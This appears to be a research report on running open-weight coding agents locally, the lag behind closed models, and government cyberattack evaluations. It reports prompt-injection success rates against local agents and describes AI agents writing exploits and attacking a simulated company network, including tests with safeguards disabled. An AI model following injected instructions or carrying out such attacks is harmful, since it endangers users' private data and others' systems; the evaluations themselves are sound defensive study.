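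Mixture-of-experts models are attractive on machines with plenty of memory but modest speed. When memory is scarcer, a dense model may be better. Meta compared the two designs under a 32 GB memory limit and found that the dense one made 2 to 2.5 times better use of training compute. It chose the dense design for Muse Glimmer and recovered some speed with speculative decoding, in which a small helper model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them together. LMSYS's *SGLang Adds Day-0 Support for Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports up to 236 tokens per second for one user on an RTX 5090, NVIDIA's top gaming card, with 4-bit weights and speculative decoding.

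### Long prompts and slow first responses

In agent work, a model processes far more text than it generates, whereas in chat it usually receives short questions and gives longer answers. In one of Raschka's runs with a local model in Claude Code, the model processed about 578,000 input tokens over 25 turns and generated 4,500.

A laptop reads tokens faster than it writes them, but reading can still take most of the time. In *Nine coding harnesses vs your laptop*, nasutton assumes a laptop that reads 90 tokens per second and writes 10. At those speeds, each 1,000 tokens of prompt adds about 11 seconds before the model starts to answer. If the laptop had to read everything in Raschka's run from scratch, reading would take an hour and 47 minutes and writing less than eight minutes.

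The harness's opening prompt alone can cause a long wait. Liu and Han measured Claude Code's instructions and tool definitions at 16,600 tokens, which this laptop would take about three minutes to process. OpenCode's 7,000 tokens would take 78 seconds, and mini-SWE-agent's 800 would take nine seconds. nasutton is developing a competing harness for Apple computers, but the calculation applies to any machine with these speeds.

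Caching the unchanged start of the prompt avoids most of the rereading, but the stored keys and values take up memory. When a harness shortens the history to save space, the machine has to reread everything after the change. A small harness with a stable prompt therefore helps much more on a laptop than on a data-centre server.

### Errors that add up

Small losses of accuracy also matter more in agent work, where a two-point difference that a chat user would hardly notice can decide whether an agent is useful. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the task, the chance of completing *n* steps is *p*ⁿ. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step completes a 20-step task 82% of the time, while one that is 97% reliable completes it 54% of the time. Over 100 steps, the figures are 37% and 5%.

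This model is too pessimistic, because agents can recover from many errors. If an agent notices and repairs a share *r* of its errors, the reliability of each step rises to:

1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)

If the agents recover from 80% of failed steps (*r* = 80%), the one with 99% reliability per step completes a 20-step task 96% of the time, and the one with 97% reliability does so 89% of the time. Recovery narrows the gap between them from 27 percentage points to 7, but it takes extra steps, which are slow on a laptop.

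Errors that software can detect are the easiest to repair. If a model writes a valid tool call 97% of the time and the harness allows one retry, 99.9% of calls end up valid, assuming the attempts are independent. Mavrin's harness for gpt-oss-20b allows up to ten retries when a call is malformed. Retries don't help with a valid command that does the wrong thing, and they help little when the model keeps making the same mistake.

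Ellis (2026), who runs a small software business, describes the second problem from experience in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*. Ellis says the graphics card for the business's local models paid for itself within two or three months, but still doesn't trust Qwen to work unsupervised. According to Ellis, the model's worst faults are infinite loops and hallucinations, which show up most when people quantize it to fit a consumer card.

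### What lower precision does to tool calls

In tests that use single questions, 4-bit weights usually reduce a model's accuracy only slightly. Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, tested whether this also holds for agents. They ran Gemma 4 and Qwen models at 16, 8 and 4 bits on τ²-bench, where an agent helps simulated customers of a shop or a phone company. Each version attempted 114 tasks four times, and only the agent's precision changed.

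No model's final score changed significantly, but one model made many more errors along the way. These are the results for Gemma 4 31B on the phone-company tasks:

| | 16-bit | 4-bit | 4-bit with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | 66.7% | 65.4% | 71.3% |
| Calls to tools the agent didn't have | 19.5% | 38.3% | 2.9% |
| Failed calls per conversation | 1.45 | 3.64 | 0.21 |

Almost all the wrong calls were to real tools that only the customer could use, such as the switch for airplane mode. The 16-bit model made the same mistakes less often. The error rate didn't rise at 8 bits.

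The final score barely changed because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per conversation, and the agent recovered from failures equally often at both precisions. When Jang and colleagues used the same runs to estimate scores under a limit of two failures, the gap between 16 and 4 bits grew from 1.3 points to 16.7. Even two mistakes may be too many for an agent that can delete files or send messages.

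Their explanation is that rounding the weights matters most where the model was already nearly undecided between two tools. They didn't record the model's probabilities, so the evidence for this is indirect. The explanation does fit the results for Qwen3.6-27B, which almost never called a wrong tool at 16 bits and did no worse at 4. A high error rate at 16 bits suggests that rounding will cause more errors, but doesn't guarantee it. The mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 also called wrong tools 19% of the time at 16 bits, and its rate rose only slightly at 4.

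The last column of the table shows how much a harness can help with this. After each failed call, the harness reminded the model which tools it had and asked it to correct the call. With these reminders, the 4-bit model scored higher than the 16-bit model did without them.

Tests on programming found a similar mixture of stable scores and changed behaviour. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) gave four older models 115 competition problems and a tool for running Python. They found no significant loss of accuracy at 4 bits. Over three rounds, the smallest model solved 27 problems at 16 bits and 25 with one 4-bit method, but it solved 17 of the 27 without running any code and none of the 25 that way. The largest model's score fell from 13.9% to about 11%, a drop that was close to significant. All the models solved so few problems that the test could have missed a real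 loss, and five tool calls per problem leave little time for errors to build up.

Other results depend heavily on the set-up. Hu (2026), in *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, compared how well two small models recovered from temporary tool failures when each ran at 8 and 4 bits. Depending on the prompt, the Qwen model scored anywhere from 35 points higher at 8 bits to 50 points higher at 4 bits. With only 20 tasks, a comparison using a single prompt could have supported either conclusion.

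The damage is clearer at very low precision. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested three models on tool use in Polish, at precisions from 8 bits down to 2. It advises against running them below 3 bits for agent work. One model did surprisingly well at 3 bits, but its performance collapsed at the next step down. Another was so poor at using tools that precision hardly mattered until 2 bits, where it lost what ability it had.

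For larger programming tasks, the available figures don't separate the effects of precision and harness. Red Hat's score of 65.0% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in Pi came from a 4-bit version. *Coding Agent Leaderboard* also lists Alibaba's own score of 73.4%, from a 16-bit version in the company's harness. The 4-bit version scored about 10 points lower in OpenCode than in Pi, so the choice of harness could easily account for the eight-point gap.

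A cautious user would choose 8 bits where memory allows. With 4 bits, they would check the logs for failed calls, because a run can get a good final score despite them.

### Two tests of local coding agents

Raschka ran local models on a Mac Mini with an M4 chip and on a DGX Spark, a small NVIDIA desktop computer. The main models were Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and the similarly sized North Mini Code from the Canadian company Cohere. With prompts of up to 50,000 words, these used up to 30 GB of memory. They generated about 40 tokens per second on the Mac and 30 on the DGX Spark, which Raschka considers about as fast as GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort.

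Raschka then gave the agents five small programming tasks. Qwen3.6 solved four in Qwen Code, the harness from its own developer, and all five in both Codex and Claude Code. North Mini Code also solved four in Qwen Code and five in Claude Code. Gemma 4 E2B, a much smaller model, failed most in Qwen Code but did reasonably well in Claude Code.

Claude Code used about twice as many tokens as Codex, mostly because it sent more of the earlier conversation back to the model. The three larger models used similar numbers of tokens within the same harness, so the harness largely determined how much computation the machine had to do.

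Five tasks are too few to rank harnesses, since an agent that solves only 55% of such tasks would still solve all five about one time in 20. The test does show that a desktop computer can run a complete coding agent at a usable speed. Raschka finds models of this size sufficient for many tasks but still mainly uses Codex and Claude Code with closed models.

A harness can send data off the machine even when the model runs locally. Raschka had another agent inspect Qwen Code's source, and it found that the harness sends usage data to Alibaba's servers unless the user turns this off. Codex and Claude Code have similar defaults. Because Claude Code is closed source, users can't easily check what it sends.

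Mavrin ran a larger test of a local model, gpt-oss-20b, on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Qwen3.5-27B had a higher published score, 72.4%, but Mavrin chose gpt-oss-20b because its mixture-of-experts design needs less computation per token. With high reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b scored 60.4% in Mavrin's harness (95% confidence interval 56.2% to 64.8%).

That score may be hard to match on a small graphics card. Mavrin had to restart high-effort runs that overflowed a context of 131,072 tokens, so the medium-effort score of 53.3% is probably a better guide for someone with less memory. The study shows how well the model performs but not how fast it would run at home, because Mavrin doesn't name the card used.

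### What the best local models can do

Late in 2026, the strongest models for a single consumer machine have roughly 27 to 35 billion parameters. The table combines Meta's scores for the first three models with Alibaba's for Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.6, a closed Anthropic model:

| Test | Gemma 4 31B | Muse Glimmer 30B | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 43.4 | 51.7 | 60.7 | 73.0 | 78.2 |
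| SWE-bench Pro | 36.9 | 51.2 | 50.2 | 61.7 | 53.4 |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 58.5 | 65.9 | 75.6 | 84.3 | 72.7 |
| MCP Atlas (using outside tools) | 54.2 | 75.5 | 62.5 | – | – |
| τ³-Banking (customer service) | 15.1 | 23.5 | 16.7 | – | – |

Differences of a few points between these benchmark scores mean little, because two companies can report very different scores for the same model. Meta reports 75.6 for Qwen3.6-27B on OSWorld-Verified, while Alibaba reports 63.9. Alibaba also corrected faulty SWE-bench Pro tasks before testing its own models but used Anthropic's published score for Opus, so Qwen3.8-27B's lead over Opus on that benchmark is doubtful.

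Qwen3.8-27B can repair code, work at the command line and operate desktop programs about as well as a leading closed model from earlier in 2026. On DeepSWE, which tests harder programming tasks, it scored 42.2%, up from 13.3% for Qwen3.6-27B.

Gemma 4 is harder to judge. Vaughan (2026), in *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B*, lists a SWE-bench score of only 17.4% for its 26-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts version. But Boykis (2026), in *Running local models is good now*, uses that version for real programming on a 2022 Mac with 64 GB of memory, and estimates its accuracy and speed at about 75% of a frontier model's. This is a personal estimate based on jobs such as splitting a script into modules and writing tests, which are easier than many benchmark tasks. A poor match with the harness may also have lowered the benchmark score. For the 31-billion-parameter version, Vaughan lists 52.0%, while Meta measured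 66.6% on SWE-bench Verified.

Long professional tasks remain difficult for local agents. Qwen3.8-27B passed only 20.4% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of agent work, and each of the three models that Meta tested on τ³-Banking solved less than a quarter of the tasks. Local agents are also vulnerable to malicious instructions in the material they read. In Meta's test, such attacks succeeded 28.4% of the time against Muse Glimmer, 25.6% against Gemma 4 31B and 40.3% against Qwen3.6-27B. This matters to anyone who lets an agent with access to private files read web pages or email.

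### How far local models trail the frontier

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming graphics card, then under $2,500, could run models that matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer.

A newer comparison gives a slightly shorter lag. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released on August 14, 2026, came within a point of GLM-5.2 on that index, which combines nine tests of knowledge, reasoning and agent work. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, measures lag by finding the first closed model with at least the same score. In June, that method matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months before it, in early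 March. Qwen3.8-27B therefore reached roughly GPT-5.4's level about five months after that model's release. The match is approximate because GLM-5.2's own score rose from 51 to 53 between June and August.

For comparison, the largest open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months in 2026 on a different index, according to Epoch AI. On these figures, running a model without a data centre adds surprisingly little delay. But Qwen3.8-27B was still well below the best models of the day. Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index in June, and it led Qwen3.8-27B by almost 11 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

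The practical lag is probably longer than five months, because Qwen3.8-27B needs its highest reasoning setting to score 52. Qubrid, a company that sells access to models, lists 44 for the medium setting and 35 with reasoning off. High effort requires many more tokens, which a laptop generates slowly. Lower effort doesn't always save time either, since Qwen warns that it can lead to more failures and retries in agent work. A user may also have to run the model at 4 bits and with a shorter context than the benchmark allowed.

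The lag also grows between releases. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* still places Qwen3.8-27B at the top of its size class, alongside Nanbeige4.3-33B. Someone who runs it in December 2026 has an agent at roughly the level closed models reached nine months earlier.

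## How far open-weight agents lag behind closed ones

The largest open-weight models won't fit on a desktop computer, but they trail the best closed models by less than Qwen3.8-27B does. By most broad measures, they match what closed models could do three to six months earlier. On tests with private questions, the lag is eight to ten months. The harness seems to account for little of the lag.

### Counting back from an open model's score

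The usual way to measure the lag is to take the best open-weight score on a given day and find when a public closed model first scored at least as high:

lag = today's date − first date on which a public closed model reached that score

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared open-weight and closed models on December 3, using an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 points. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

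Kimi's lag was 64 days on November 4, when Moonshot published the weights. It has grown by a day every day since, because the model's score hasn't changed. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Moonshot had been selling access to the model since October 23. Counting from that date gives a lag of 52 days.

The later date is the right one for someone who doesn't want to depend on Moonshot. But Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, so its weights would need about 1,500 GB of storage even at 4 bits each. Most small groups would have to rent it from a hosting company.

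### Delays that the measure leaves out

Copying a harness also takes time, but this delay mostly overlaps with the model lag, because programmers can copy a commercial agent's harness while they wait for a good enough open-weight model. The OpenManus and OpenDevin projects did this. An open agent catches up once both the harness and the model are ready, so its lag is the longer of the two delays.

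People may also take a long time to put a model to use. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025. Yet Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration. They contrast R1 with GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, which they consider capable of many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue. Both models date from the summer of 2026, about a year and a half after R1.

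Closed developers also have unreleased models, and Raschka notes that these developers may have reached the matching scores earlier in private. Outsiders can't measure this lead, but if Anthropic had finished Fable 5.1 two months before releasing it, Kimi's true lag would be about five months instead of three.

Counting back measures how long ago closed models first reached the level open-weight models have now, but not how long open-weight models will take to reach today's closed frontier. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, explains the difference. It measures the time from when a closed model first crosses a score threshold to when an open-weight model does. For the highest closed scores, that time is still unknown because no open-weight model has matched Fable 5.2's 368 points.

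### Estimates from three to ten months

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading closed model wasn't significantly better. The lag averaged four months. This method favors open-weight models, because an open model can count as matching a closed one without scoring higher. When Epoch AI required the open model to have a higher estimated score, the average lag rose to six months.

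The average gap in the index was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Other companies raised the frontier between those releases, so the lag may be shorter than eight months, but by this comparison four months looks like a low estimate.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. The estimate uses data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of task an agent can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight one (2 to the power of 4.4 ÷ 5.5). Mozilla puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours,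 which would correspond to about 7 hours for an open-weight model.

Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction, and it may rest on few open-weight models. A reader of the LessWrong analysis pointed out that the last Chinese model METR had tested was the November 2025 version of Kimi K2. It scored 58 minutes, level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was then more than eight months old. Mozilla also campaigns for open-source AI, so it has a stake in the result, although its report includes a section on where closed models still lead.

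The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested one model closely. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the Chinese model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. It then fitted a statistical model to the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks, giving each AI model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that a model solves a task is:

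*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The method rates models by ability and tasks by difficulty, and a model solves a task half the time when the two ratings are equal. This puts easy and hard benchmarks on one scale, so a model gains little by solving tasks that every model solves. CAISI sells no product, but it belongs to a government that competes with China in AI.

The LessWrong analysis, which covers 17 benchmarks and about 110 threshold crossings, gives the longest estimate of the lag. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the nine benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on the eight with private questions. The analysis comes from the people who run WeirdML, one of the private benchmarks.

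| Source | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Artificial Analysis index, December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Own index, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| Mozilla | METR task lengths | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 on its release in June 2026 | 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

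### Why the figures differ

The estimated lag depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. CAISI put GLM-5.2 six months behind, but yaroslavvb put it 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. A forum post, *How far do open weights trail the frontier*, repeated the calculation with Epoch AI's index and got a noticeably different curve, without the sudden fall at the end of the Artificial Analysis curve.

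On a set of maths competition problems, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 95.7%. Both scores are too close to the maximum to show which model is better. Scores were well below the maximum on CAISI's own PortBench, which requires an agent to rewrite command-line programs in another language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, Opus 4.8 60.7% and GPT-5.5 78.0%.

PortBench is also private, so developers can't tune their models to it. Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, claimed that the model's coding ability was between Claude Opus 4.7's and 4.8's. But CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks, which would explain this result and the longer lag on private tests.

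Faulty hosting may account for some of that longer lag. People who run private benchmarks often use outside hosting companies to keep their questions away from Chinese developers, and those companies sometimes serve a model badly. The LessWrong post describes this risk, and Moonshot found the same problem when it tested companies that host its models. Some private questions may also have reached developers of closed models. OpenAI, for example, has had access to part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath. If this raised closed models' scores, the lag would look longer than it is.

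How far Kimi K3.1 Pro lags behind closed models depends heavily on the task. Moonshot reports 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, but only 38.1% against 63.3% on Terminal-Bench Science. Franzen points out that Moonshot combined its own results with other people's and that the agent software differed. A 25-point gap is still large enough to make a research group keep a closed model for scientific computing. Mozilla lists another weakness of open-weight models, which affects agents on long jobs. On a test of finding several facts in a million-token text, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 89%.

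Open-weight models also lag further behind in vision and spatial reasoning than the general indexes suggest. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months on a test using photographs of furniture assembly, and at six to seven months on cyber skills.

Kimi K3 was 95 days behind closed models when Moonshot published its weights in late July. By the time Moonshot published K3.1 Pro 100 days later, K3 was 195 days behind. Anyone who used K3 for that whole period had a model that was on average almost five months behind. Release-day figures, which developers prefer to quote, therefore understate the lag users experience.

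Cloutier and colleagues name distillation, here meaning training on closed models' outputs, as one reason no advance stays secret for long. Distillation shortens the lag but can't remove it, because a closed model has to be available before anyone can train on its outputs. Copying answers to familiar kinds of questions may also raise public benchmark scores more than it raises ability on new problems, though none of these studies measures the two effects separately.

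### Whether the gap is closing

In June 2026, the headline index from Artificial Analysis suggested that the lag would soon disappear. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, drew a straight line through the shrinking lag since the summer of 2024, which reached zero on December 3, 2026. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date. Raschka used a different Artificial Analysis index, but Kimi K3.1 Pro hadn't taken the lead on the headline index either, having placed fourth at its launch in October.

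Dborin didn't trust the line, so he repeated the analysis on all 18 measures that Artificial Analysis provides. He found that the average lag had stayed just under five months throughout. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but the lag on most other measures had grown moderately. The 18 measures overlap, because some are indexes that combine others, and several are old tests that the best models have nearly saturated. Even so, the result is good evidence that the gap is not closing in general. It also goes against Dborin's commercial interest, because he founded Doubleword, which sells services for running open models.

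Epoch AI did not find that the gap was narrowing either. The average lag it found was three months for January 2023 to October 2025 and four months for early 2026. The LessWrong analysis found that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

Cloutier and colleagues are more optimistic about open models. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and find that open-weight models matched the first closed model of each era in half the time it took in the era before. They tested most of the models themselves, and ran the open ones with the software and settings in use at the time of release. But this measures how fast others copy a breakthrough. By the time an open-weight model matches the first closed reasoning model, for example, the closed developers may have released two better ones. Three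 eras are also very few points for a trend. Their employer, SemiAnalysis, sells research on the finances of Anthropic and OpenAI to investors and companies with money at stake in the answer.

Mozilla's figures show the task length of open-weight models doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. Dborin's line is a good reason not to rely on that projection, and Mozilla itself writes that the gap "resets every release cycle".

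The lag has clearly shrunk for coding agents, but most of the evidence suggests it has stayed about the same or grown a little for other kinds of work.

### How many people use open-weight models

Traffic figures suggest that many people already find open-weight models good enough. OpenRouter passes requests on to models from many companies. According to Mozilla, DeepSeek became the service's most requested developer on August 3, 2026, after Google had led for 51 weeks. Eight of the top ten models by tokens processed that month were open-weight, and seven of those were Chinese.

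OpenRouter's customers aren't typical, because they chose a service that makes it easy to switch to a cheaper model. Its figures also leave out everyone who buys directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. OpenRouter benefits from publicity about its rankings, and the payments company Stripe agreed to buy it in August.

Hosting companies also report large volumes. Cloutier and colleagues cite Fireworks AI's figure of more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's developer service processed at the end of March. The two figures come from different months, and Fireworks AI published its figure while announcing new funding.

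Cline, which makes an open-source harness of the same name, has reported the fastest growth. Its chief executive, Renee Huang, said that token use had grown 20-fold in four months, with a turning point in May when several strong open-weight models came out (Faye, 2026, *AI coding harness openness drives Cline's open-weight growth*). Huang spoke at an event held by CoreWeave, which rents out computing power and runs much of Cline's traffic. Huang didn't say how much of the growth came from open-weight models or how many people were behind it. Agents resend long prompts at every step, so a modest number of new users with long tasks can add many tokens.

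Surveys give a better idea of what people do with the models. Mozilla and the research firm SlashData questioned 1,494 developers in May 2026, all of whom were adding AI features to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* gives these results:

| | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Developers who use them | 79% | 71% |
| Of those, running a pilot | 60% | 65% |
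| Of those, running them in production | 51% | 63% |
| In production, small businesses | 53% | 54% |
| In production, large enterprises | 57% | 73% |

Half of the developers used both kinds. The 12-point difference in production is a gap in use and can't be read as a delay, because the survey doesn't show whether the remaining projects will reach production later.

SlashData attributes the gap to the work of running a model, and says that the harness, hosting and ways to manage upgrades all need improvement. Its main argument is that large companies, which can afford more staff and computing power, do hardly better with open models than small companies do. The developers' complaints fit this explanation. In Mozilla's breakdown, 27% named the cost of infrastructure, 24% maintenance and 23% deployment, while 17% said the models weren't good enough.

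But 17% isn't negligible, and developers who found open models too weak may have ruled them out before they had anything to deploy. Large companies may also avoid Chinese models for legal or political reasons, or already have contracts with closed providers. The survey supports the view that operating a model is a serious obstacle, but it doesn't show that better tools would close the gap. SlashData sells this kind of research, and Mozilla builds and promotes open-source tools.

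A low-resource actor may care less about most of these obstacles. Someone who wants an agent for a single project doesn't need the reliability, support or security certificates that a bank does.

### How much of the lag comes from the harness

The lag doesn't shrink when all models use the same harness, so better harnesses are not the main reason closed models lead. CAISI ran every model's agent tasks in the same kind of simple ReAct loop and still found GLM-5.2 six months behind overall and far behind on PortBench. The LessWrong analysis found the longest lag on private benchmarks, including three (WeirdML, SimpleBench and METR's) that each had one organisation testing all the models in the same way.

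Artificial Analysis tests every model on office work in its own open harness, Stirrup (*Kimi K2.6*, 2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 1,534 on that test and K3.1 Pro scored 1,846, which means that graders would prefer the newer model's work about 86% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1,866. Since the harness was the same and K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, Moonshot nearly caught up with Opus by training the model.

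A developer's own harness doesn't necessarily raise its model's score much. In Moonshot's figures, reproduced by SemiAnalysis, Kimi K3 scored 67.5% on the programming benchmark DeepSWE in Moonshot's own harness, Kimi Code, and 67.3% in mini-SWE-agent.

Switching from one working harness to a better one is worth roughly less than a month of progress at the closed frontier, or at most about a quarter of a four-month lag. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 57.3% of the tasks in MiniMax's test, and OpenHands lists 80.0% for Claude Fable 5, which came out four months later. The closed frontier therefore rose by five or six points a month, while switching between working harnesses usually changes a pass rate by only a few points. The two SWE-bench Pro scores come from different testers, so this estimate is only an order of magnitude.

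A harness that doesn't suit the model causes a far larger loss. gpt-oss-120b scored roughly 30 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than OpenAI had reported. At the same rate of progress, a loss that large would set an agent back by more than five months, so fixing the harness is likely to be quicker than waiting for a better model.

The harness may also matter more in products whose developers trained the model and the harness together. Open agents took about eight months to match the launch score of OpenAI's Deep Research. Their developers spent most of that time waiting for better models and finding harnesses that suited them, and the published scores don't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

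## How open-weight agents perform in tests of cyberattack

By most estimates, open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones in tests of cyberattack, which is within the range for other kinds of work. The lag is especially important here because it gives defenders who can use the newest closed models some time to repair software before attackers can download models with similar abilities.

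Some benchmarks test whether an agent can find vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software that an attacker could use. Others test whether it can write exploits, which are programs that use such flaws, for vulnerabilities that are already known. A third kind tests whether it can carry an attack through a whole simulated network.

### Short tasks and a simulated network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. Its first published comparison of open-weight and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), covers two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

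One part of the study used 70 short tasks in areas such as web security, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI sorts them by the experience a person would need:

| Level | Typical experience | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security knowledge | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years in security | 25 |
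| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Each model had five attempts per task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier, at all four difficulty levels, though the expert level had only eight tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

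The other part used simulated networks that AISI calls cyber ranges. The main one, "The Last Ones", is a company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network and has to work through the steps in order. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of cyber ability even when it was new. AISI's headline lag is four to seven months, but DeepSeek's lag on this test was evidently longer.

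Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 lagged closed models by six to ten months in AISI's unpublished tests. The gap has narrowed, but AISI cautioned against assuming the trend would continue. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest advances AISI had seen, and in July nobody knew whether open-weight models would match them.

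### Why the gap was larger on the network

AISI doesn't know why GLM-5.2 stalled. The model may have lacked the security skill for a particular step, or it may have had the skill but failed to keep planning and working over such a long run. The number of steps it completed fits both explanations.

The structure of the test probably matters too. The short tasks are separate, but on the network an agent that can't get past one step can't reach any of the later ones. Small differences in reliability also add up over 32 steps, even though agents can retry, so two models with similar scores on short tasks could get very different results on the network.

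AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has many short tasks but only a few ranges. The ranges are also easier to attack in some respects than a well-defended company network, because nobody is watching for intruders, there are no defensive tools, and the agent isn't penalized for setting off alerts.

AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate what open-weight models can do, because it made no special effort to improve their performance, such as optimising the set-up for each one. It also ran them through outside hosting companies, which sometimes serve models badly, though AISI reports no such problem.

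### What the runs cost

At the developers' advertised prices, a network run that used all 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI also compared costs on the short tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

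About 70 DeepSeek runs on the network therefore cost as much as one Opus run. But extra runs don't help if they all stop at a step the model can't do, and DeepSeek's poor average suggests that many did. The low price is more useful on short tasks, where DeepSeek solved some problems every time.

### Kimi K3

AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, a few days before Moonshot published the weights. They used the same simulated network and ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

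ExploitBench contains 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The agent has to build the most powerful exploit it can, but it doesn't have to find the flaw, because it receives the vulnerable software and the official fix. CAISI scores this with 16 markers of progress, from causing a crash to running any code the attacker chooses, and reports the share of markers that the agent reached. A score of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half of the attacks worked.

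The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact ExploitBench scores:

| | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Vulnerabilities with full code execution | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Average step reached on the network | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 on the network, and it finished the whole attack in one of its ten runs. Four public closed models had done this before, and the best two succeeded in six and seven of ten runs. Kimi K3's one success shows that it can finish the attack, but ten runs are too few to tell how often, since the result is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 45%. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it access to the network.

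The institutes tested the US models with system-level safeguards switched off, to measure the most the models could do. The public gets the same models with those safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the work. For people without special access, the difference between what a closed model and Kimi K3 will do is therefore smaller than it appears in the table, and Kimi K3 may do more on some tasks.

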